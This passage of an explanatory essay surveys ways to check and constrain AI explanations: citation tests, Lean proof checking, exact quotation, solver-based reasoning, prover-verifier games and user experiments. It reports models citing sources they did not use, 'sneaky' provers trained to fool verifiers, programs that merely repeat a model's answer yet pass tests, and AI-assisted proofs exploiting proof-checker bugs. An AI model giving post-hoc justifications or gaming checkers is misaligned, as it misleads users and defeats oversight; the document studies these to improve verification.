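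Researchers can test whether a model used the source it cites by changing that source. Suppose a page gives Brazil's population as 213 million, and a researcher changes the figure to 253 million in the copy the model receives. If the model still answers 213 million and cites the page, it did not take the figure from there. Researchers can also remove the page and see whether the answer stays the same, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have both known the fact and used the page. Jonas Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for citing a source the model did not use, and estimated in 2024 that this accounted for up to 57% of the citations in their experiment.

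This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know Brazil's population, because a page from the statistics office supports the figure whether the model read it before or after answering. But if the model searches for pages that agree with an answer it has already given, it will find some for false answers too.

Suppose that 10% of a model's claims are false, and that it can find a page that seems to support 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. Then 6.6% of the claims with citations are false. If a neutral search found apparent support for only 20% of the false claims, that share would fall to 2.3%. A verifier that runs its own search and also looks for evidence against the claim is therefore a better check than one that reads only the pages the answering model chose.

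### What a proof checker can establish

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how fluent the proof is or which model wrote it. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, adds that users can export proofs and check them with separate software.

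The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, which may differ from the question someone meant to ask. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample to the statement. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone who tried to prove it would notice something was wrong. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

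A Lean expert can spot such slips in two lines of code, but the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most mistakes in such an intricate statement would make it false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

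Lean also can't supply facts about the world. It could confirm that 213 million is less than two thirds of 440 million, but not that these are the populations of Brazil and South America.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error invalidated. One bad source can similarly produce many false claims.

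None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, although around 45% of all the papers did, according to Xena. If someone had translated the faulty argument into Lean, the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are poor evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because more than half of the papers had no code, and a single error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also counts 14 other papers that needed repairs, which it describes as normal for research mathematics.

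A manuscript can also come with Lean code without having a checked main result. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later counted 290 of 722 results with Lean code (about 40%), and noted that in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves roughly 252, or 35% of the manuscripts, with code that at least stated it.

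One of the 38 is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The paper claims to prove it in full, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the corollary is itself an achievement. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could have thought that Lean had checked the whole result. Xena had no reason to think the remaining checks would fail, but as of mid-November no one had yet done them systematically.

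Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof before seeing the code run. It eventually ran on a machine with 96 processor cores.

### When the proof checker has a bug

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a flaw in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the flaw, and the team released a fix within an hour.

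A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this flaw, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Running both programs would have caught a proof that relied on the flaw by accident. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Separately written checkers protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger a bug in each program, but less well against a person or an AI system that searches for a proof to defeat them both.

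AI systems also help find such flaws before anyone exploits them. Lean's September release fixed three more flaws in the kernel, all found through adversarial testing with AI.

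## How can a model's explanations be constrained?

Even a good verifier misses some false answers, and users often see an answer before anyone has checked it. Constraints on explanations are meant to make those answers less misleading. The proposals restrict five things: whether a model explains its answer, what evidence it may use, what form the explanation takes, how confident it sounds, and whether it includes reasons against the answer. Nobody can reliably make explanations faithful to how the model reached its answer, so most of these constraints are meant only to produce explanations that a reader or a program can check.

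### Explaining only some answers

The simplest rule is to show the answer without an explanation. This prevents explanations from misleading the user, but it doesn't correct false answers, and people in the trivia experiment accepted most of those even without an explanation.

A less drastic rule lets the model explain an answer only after the answer has passed a check. If the evidence contradicts the answer, the system should correct it, so the original answer needs no explanation. The rule matters most when the verifier finds too little evidence either way. For instance, if it found Brazil's population but not the continent's, the user would see "yes" without an explanation.

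In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, this rule would reduce the number of false claims with an explanation from 100 to 20, but it would also remove the explanations from 90 true claims. The remaining 20 false claims might also become more convincing if users learned that only answers that had passed the check were explained.

A system could also check the explanation itself. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built a program that translates each step of an explanation into formal logic and tests whether it follows from stated premises. They used the program to train models and help them correct their reasoning, not to decide which explanations to show, but their results suggest the drawbacks of showing only explanations that pass the test.

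| Questions | Answers that were right | Explanations that passed | Right answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

On the logic puzzles, showing only the explanations that passed would have hidden the explanations for 89% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones. On the biomedical questions, it would have hidden them for 79% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones, which is hardly better than hiding three quarters of the explanations at random.

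The main objection to withholding explanations is that experts use them to find errors. Explanations did help people correct wrong answers to the law school admission questions, but supporters of withholding can reply that such cases are unusual. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's finding that explanations rarely enable users to verify an AI's predictions. It also proposes a way to identify the cases where explanations help, by measuring error verifiability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. A developer could then show explanations for logic questions and withhold them for trivia. Existing models scored poorly on this measure with both human and model raters.

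### Quoting sources word for word

A rule might allow only exact quotations as evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind. The model, GopherCite, reads web pages found through Google Search, then writes an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page.

GopherCite enforces exact quotation while the model writes. Once the model opens a quotation, the software allows only words that continue a passage in the retrieved pages. If the page reads "Brazil has 213 million inhabitants" and the model has copied "Brazil has", the next word must be "213", even if the model gave "300" a higher probability.

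Instructions alone are much less reliable. The largest version of GopherCite quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without enforcement. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) told newer models to copy parents' exact words from transcripts. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 95.0% of its quotations, GPT-5.4 for 46.9% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview for 40.6%. Some failures were only differences in punctuation, and the test covered just ten transcripts.

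Products now avoid misquotation by not letting the model retype the source. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a Claude feature in which software splits a document into sentences, the model outputs pointers to the sentences it cites, and the software copies out the text. Simon Willison, a software developer, traces the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic guarantees that each pointer leads to a real passage in the supplied documents. It does not guarantee that every value the model extracts will have a citation, and it advises developers to check for missing ones. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) instead trains a model to quote more often, which makes exact quotation more likely but does not enforce it.

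### How true quotations mislead

Requiring exact quotations would not have fixed the explanation about Brazil. Every fact in it was true, so the chatbot could have quoted a sentence for each one and still answered "yes". A quotation rule ensures that the quoted words appear in the source, but the model still selects which words to quote.

Menick and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that the quotation be enough to convince a reader that the whole answer is true. The "yes" about Brazil would fail this test because nothing in the explanation gives the continent's total. But software can't enforce this requirement the way it enforces exact copying, so the researchers had people rate answers and trained a second model to predict the ratings. They used the predicted ratings to train GopherCite and to choose among its candidate answers. Raters found the answers both plausible and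 supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for longer explanations.

An answer can be supported in this sense and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, raters judged 59.3% of the answers from one version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such mistakes. Few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer.

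They also acknowledge that a model can pick the one favourable study and leave out several that failed to replicate it. They suggest using a second model to search for quotations against the answer, but they did not build one. For Brazil, it might quote the figure of 48.5%. They don't think a list of approved sources would be enough, because even good sources contain errors and no list would cover every question.

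Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". Brazil's share of South America's population would be another example if no page stated it, because a reader would have to combine two figures and GopherCite could give only one quotation.

### What quotation costs the reader

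Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what users gain and lose as answers move away from the source's words. They had GPT-4 answer questions in several styles from the same set of quotations, and paid people to rate the answers and check them. If *Q* stands for the quotations behind a sentence and *u* for the sentence itself, the styles differ in how the two relate:

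- A quoted sentence contains *Q* word for word.
- A paraphrase has the same content as *Q*, so each implies the other (*Q* ⇔ *u*).
- An entailed sentence may leave things out or draw a conclusion, but adds nothing that *Q* does not imply (*Q* ⇒ *u*).
- A free-form sentence may add claims of its own.

People checked quoted answers fastest. Paraphrased answers took over 40% longer to check, and free-form answers with citations added afterwards took about three times as long as quoted ones. But people found quoted answers less useful, partly because some didn't state a conclusion. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer described an Argentine director and a British one without saying that their countries differed, while the entailed answer began with "No".

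A quoted answer about Brazil would similarly put 213 million next to 440 million and leave the division to the reader. An entailed answer could add that the first is about 48% of the second. This seems a reasonable compromise when the question needs only one easy step, though someone then has to check the division as well as the quotations. Worledge and colleagues favour answers that stay close to the source where mistakes have serious consequences and users check often.

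### Choosing the evidence before writing

GopherCite writes its answer before its quotation, so the quotation supports an answer that the model has already fixed. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order. Their system works in three steps:

1. It selects passages from the source documents that bear on the question, and drops any it cannot find word for word in the documents.
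2. It sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes one sentence at a time, using the next group of passages and the sentences already written.

For the question about Brazil, the system might select 213 million from one page and 440 million from another, and group them. Before answering "yes" or "no", it would write that Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. The selected passages also serve as citations, so the reader can check a few words instead of a whole page.

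The method cut fact-checking effort by more than half. When Google's Gemini answered questions this way, 78.7% of its sentences passed an automatic test for support, compared with 49.8% when it wrote the text and citations together. The average length of the cited text fell from about 2,150 tokens (words or parts of words) per sentence to 65. In summaries of several documents, however, the share of supported sentences fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. The third step encourages the model to write only from the selected passages but doesn't force it to, and about a fifth of the sentences on each task failed the test. The system can also select the wrong passages, and careful writing can't restore a fact they leave out, such as the continent's total.

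*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, recommending that citations be added or checked after drafting for most high-stakes uses. But it compared this with writing an answer and its citations in one pass, not with selecting the evidence first. It also found that the quality of the search mattered most under either method. A cautious developer could choose evidence before the model writes and run a separate search afterwards.

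### Steps that a program can run

A rule on form requires the model to write its reasoning as something a computer can execute. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a question into a formal language, a solver (a program that finds what follows from a set of rules) works out the result, and a model or a fixed set of rules turns the result back into prose. For Brazil, three lines of Python would do, with populations in millions:

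```
brazil = 213
continent = 440
print(brazil / continent > 2/3)
```

The program prints "False", because the share is about 0.48. If the chatbot still answered "yes", it would now obviously contradict its own explanation. Running the program guarantees that the result follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are true or that the program answers the user's question. For example, if the model entered 300 million for the continent, the program would print "True".

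This is the usual objection to formal explanations: a valid derivation can start from a false premise, and the formal setting may make the conclusion look more certain than it is. Feng and colleagues' reply is to make the premises visible. In one of their examples, a chatbot explains that Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. VeriCoT goes through the explanation step by step and lists what each step relies on:

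| Step in the explanation | Premise it needs | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same facts | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The source document |
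| Charlie qualifies | None beyond the earlier steps | |

VeriCoT would have rejected the second step as inconsistent if it had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, and would have marked the third step as ungrounded if the document had contained no rule about children. A reader can then concentrate on a short list of premises. If VeriCoT were applied to the Brazil example, the list would include "South America has 300 million inhabitants", which a reader could look up.

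VeriCoT also uses a language model to judge whether the premises are acceptable, and it accepted most of them. This check provides less assurance than the solver because the judging model may make the same mistakes as the first model.

### Programs that only repeat the answer

A model can satisfy a rule on form without doing what the rule intends. For example, a model told to answer with a program can write `print("Yes")`, which runs but doesn't explain the answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs among 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. The researchers had told the models to leave the solving to the program, but the models did at least some solving in 85% of the reasoning traces.

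Most programs then worked out the answer from scratch. About 9% of those that ran took all or part of it from the trace, and 47 only printed an answer that the model had already reached. Nineteen of these 47 repeated a wrong answer. When the trace contained a wrong answer, 32% of the programs that searched for themselves still found the right one. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer passed, so a tester who checked only the results would miss the copying.

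Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving in the traces by only about a quarter. Hiding the problem's values reduced it by 97% without making the programs less accurate. The model wrote its program with placeholders, which received the real values only when the program ran. A similar design would suit the question about Brazil. The model would write the division without seeing any populations, and the software would fill them in from a statistics office's table. That would prevent the model from printing a remembered "yes" and also deal with the false premise, if the table was right.

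The last step, reporting the program's result to the user, can also go wrong. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) is about the prose a model writes to report a solver's verdict. The solver's guarantee does not cover that prose. A chatbot could run the three lines above, get "False", and still write a paragraph that leaves the reader thinking the answer is "yes". Using fixed wording for each possible result would prevent this, but the prose would be stiffer.

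Mathematicians already use explanations that a computer can check. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system writes a proof in Lean, a separate checker verifies every step, and human mathematicians then add an explanation for readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI released Lean code with its proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, so anyone can run the code to check the result. Most questions people ask chatbots have no formal version like this, but many contain a sum or a comparison that a short program could compute.

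### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A rule on wording would tie an explanation's tone and length to an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, such as a separate model's score or the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

GopherCite includes a simple version of this rule: it outputs "I don't know" if the score for its best answer falls below a threshold. When it declined a little under a third of the factual questions, 90% of its remaining answers were good, compared with 80% when it answered every question. Out of 100 questions, it would then give roughly 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20. That avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, so the rule is worthwhile if a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a missing good one.

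Adjusting the wording to the level of confidence would keep more of the good answers. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) discusses using a recommender system's confidence to set the tone, so that a film the system is unsure about gets a less persuasive explanation. The paper lists this as a direction for research and does not test it. It also warns against confusing the system's confidence in the recommendation with the language model's confidence in the text it writes.

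The same confusion could easily arise in the Brazil example. The facts in the explanation are true and widely repeated, so a model would probably give nearly every word a high probability. The average over the whole text would then be high, even if the model was close to undecided about the two thirds. The probability therefore has to be measured on the answer alone. If it came out at 55%, the chatbot might write "Possibly, but I am not sure" and leave out the explanation.

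*Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that Steyvers and colleagues found explanations can raise people's confidence in wrong answers even when they add no useful information, so an explanation's length matters. Limiting explanations of doubtful answers to one sentence would at least remove the padding.

Developers can test whether the words a model uses to express confidence are accurate. If a model says "probably" only when its measured confidence is around 70%, about 70 of every 100 such answers should be right. Users then know how much risk they are taking, but not which answers are wrong. This approach also fails when the model is confident but wrong.

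### Reasons against the answer

A rule on balance requires the explanation to include the best case against the answer. If a chatbot answers "yes" when asked whether most South Americans live in Brazil, the user might read below it that Brazil is by far the largest country on the continent, but that about 227 million South Americans live elsewhere. That is more than Brazil's population, so the answer is wrong.

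Sarkar proposes one version of this rule, a disclaimer followed by arguments on both sides. Menick and colleagues suggest another, an opponent that searches for contrary quotations. An opponent could also help with claims that are hard to support directly. For example, to show that no American president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupation. With an opponent, the claim could stand until the opponent found a counterexample.

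The rule guarantees only that the user sees some argument against the answer. If the same model writes both sides, it may lack the fact that matters, or may give a weak objection that makes the answer look stronger. Users could also reject a correct answer because of the objection shown with it. Having separate models argue each side gives each an incentive to find the other's mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports in its review of earlier work that experiments in which people judge such debates have had mixed results.

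### Training models to write checkable explanations

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model so that its explanations would be easier to check, whereas the constraints described so far apply to a model as it writes or to what the user sees. Their method is a game between a prover, which solves a problem and shows its working, and a much smaller verifier, which estimates whether the solution is correct. A prover instructed to be "helpful" should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and one instructed to be "sneaky" should write an incorrect solution that convinces it.

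Ideally, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write (soundness). Real models only approximate this.

The game runs in rounds. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the current and earlier provers. The prover then practises against it. Let *s* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that group of solutions. Let *c* be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *h* be 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky one. The version of the reward that worked best is

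*R* = (2*c* − 1)(2*h* − 1)*s* if *s* is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

If a solution scores 0.8 above the average, a helpful prover earns 0.8 when the solution is correct and loses 0.8 when it is wrong. The signs are reversed for a sneaky prover. Either prover loses one point for any solution that scores no better than average. In the next round, the verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the previous verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones.

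### What the 2024 experiment found

Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

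The game had the opposite effect. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. Although no person took part in the training, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, but the researchers say their test of this had design flaws. The game therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. The researchers suggest using this model to train other models to find errors.

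The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier was much smaller, and when the two were equal, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%, and found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. Training on persuasiveness alone therefore seems a poor way to get explanations that people can check.

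Making solutions easier to check lowered the prover's accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the prover trained only to get right answers solved about 80%.

The method also needs training problems with known answers, and it suits mathematics better than general knowledge. A school mathematics problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, so a small verifier can find a mistake by following the working. Answering a question about Brazil requires outside facts. A sneaky prover could write that South America has 300 million inhabitants and do the division correctly, and a small verifier without the real figure could not detect the error. The provers and verifier would need access to a source, which the experiment did not test.

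### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made the tax larger than necessary by using one text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split these jobs between two models. They trained a solver purely for accuracy and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working in a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its honest role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

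On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and the gap may be partly because their prover had no space to reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached it. The translator is designed to write a post-hoc explanation for every answer, including the 43% that are wrong. This is acceptable only if readers can spot wrong answers more easily in the translated version. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they did not test them on people.

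## Do constrained explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A constraint on explanations works if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers who design constraints have mostly measured other things, such as whether a quotation supports the answer or how fast a reader can check it. A few experiments have tested users' judgments directly. They cover explanations that argue both sides, explanation length, wording that reflects the model's confidence, and evidence placed next to the answer.

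### Five ways to present the same answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

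There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of four things: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace (roughly what most commercial chatbots show), an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy *A*, the share of answers it judged correctly, and its recall *r*, the share of right answers it accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted, *w*, follows from these:

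*A* = ½(*r* + 1 − *w*), so *w* = 1 + *r* − 2*A*.

For the group that saw only the answer, *r* was 60.9% and *A* was 53.8%, so *w* was 53.3%. The paper also reports *w* directly, and its figures differ from these by up to 1.2 percentage points.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
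| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this kind of explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support that, because people who read the full trace judged just as many answers correctly. Compared with that group, people who read both sides accepted both right and wrong answers 8.3 percentage points less often, which is what a general increase in suspicion would produce.

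### Why the "false trust" ranking differs

The groups rank differently in the last column of the table. False trust is highest among people who saw only the answer, although people who read a supporting explanation accepted more wrong answers. This is because Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not the share of wrong answers that people accept.

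Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. When they see only the answer, they accept about 61 right and 53 wrong, so 47% of the answers they accept are wrong. When they also see a supporting explanation, they accept about 75 right and 58 wrong, and that share falls to 44%. It falls even though they accept about five more wrong answers, because they also accept about 14 more right ones.

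The paper's introduction says that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but by the paper's own formula they reduced it. False trust is a legitimate measure of how far someone can rely on the answers they have accepted. The number of wrong answers people accept is also a legitimate measure, and anyone worried about the harm done by each false answer needs to know it.

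### What 25 people per group can show

Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 points between two groups. The largest gap in the share of wrong answers accepted is 11.5 points, between the group shown a supporting explanation and the group shown arguments on both sides. The main text reports no significance tests, and the differences would probably not be statistically significant.

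The gap between showing people both sides and showing them the answer alone is 6.4 points. An experiment of this kind would need about 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The evidence that explanations raised acceptance of right answers is a little stronger. The supporting explanation raised it by 14 points and the full trace by 15, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

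Results from smaller subgroups call for even more caution, but one is worth testing again. When people said they already knew the answer to a problem, they judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time if they saw it alone, but 61.5% of the time if they also read arguments for and against it. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, reading both sides raised their accuracy from 46.7% to 56.7%. Arguments against a right answer may help people who can't solve the problem themselves, but cause people who already know the answer to doubt it.

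Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations, the highest share for any type, and for 56.5% of R1's full traces, the lowest. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the supporting explanations after R1 had finished, so the top-rated explanations came from a model that had taken no part in reaching the answer.

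People judged 66.7% of answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. Wrong answers may come with messier traces, which readers take as a warning. If so, a tidy summary could remove that warning.

### The cost of hearing both sides

An older experiment shows a similar but sharper trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claim. Each of the other four groups of 16 also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a one-sided explanation from ChatGPT, a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim, or the passages together with the one-sided explanation. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the percentages are mainly of historical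 interest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Arguments on both sides raised accuracy by 21 points where the one-sided explanation was wrong, and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Which kind of explanation is better overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right. Arguments on both sides lead to more correct decisions only if

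21(1 − *p*) > 14*p*,

which means that *p* must be below 60%. The figures from Palod and colleagues give almost the same threshold, 61%. In their experiment the model was right only half of the time, which favoured arguments on both sides. Most people use chatbots that are right far more often than that.

A model that is right less than 60% of the time is a poor source of advice, but arguments on both sides can still be worthwhile when errors do serious harm. For a model that is right 80% of the time, both experiments suggest that these arguments do more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is at least 2.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Distrusting every answer does more good than harm only if it is at least 4 times as bad. Hearing both sides therefore seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than a one-sided explanation does, though the thresholds are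 rough because the samples are small.

People's comments suggest why the benefit is limited. In about 42% of cases, they chose the side that argued better, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The explanation supporting it repeated that he ranked third, while the one opposing it correctly put him fifth. A reader who knew nothing about Torre had no way to choose between them. In another 27% of cases, both explanations supported the same verdict because ChatGPT failed to argue for the other side. That agreement is a helpful clue, but it would occur less often with a better model.

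Arguments on both sides were also no better than the Wikipedia passages ChatGPT had written them from. People took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. When the explanation was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages.

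### Shorter explanations and honest wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report a larger experiment on constraining the length and tone of explanations. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the questions ranged from trivia to professional exams.

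The researchers measured discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey most of it.

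In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations. Each answer came with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of it, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence for keeping explanations short, at least for readers who don't know the subject.

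People also gave lower ratings when the model said it was not sure. To see how people would respond if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the existing ratings and kept only those where the two happened to match. For example, they counted a rating of a low-confidence answer only if the person had read "I am not sure". These ratings followed the answers' actual accuracy more closely, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for all three models.

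But people's own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice part, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who learns that answer C is doubtful still doesn't know whether to pick A, B or D. Honest wording might help more if people could look the answer up, but the experiment did not test this.

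Cohen and colleagues also tried showing people the model's probabilities as numbers, with mixed results. On visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for every option recovered from 37.5% of the model's wrong answers, more than any other group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On law school admission questions, people who saw probabilities answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer.

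The puzzle experiment also hints that people use probabilities less well than a simple rule could. Under this rule, the system would impose the model's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise keep the person's choice. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% people achieved. They based this on answers people had already given and did not test the rule with users.

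### Explanations next to the evidence

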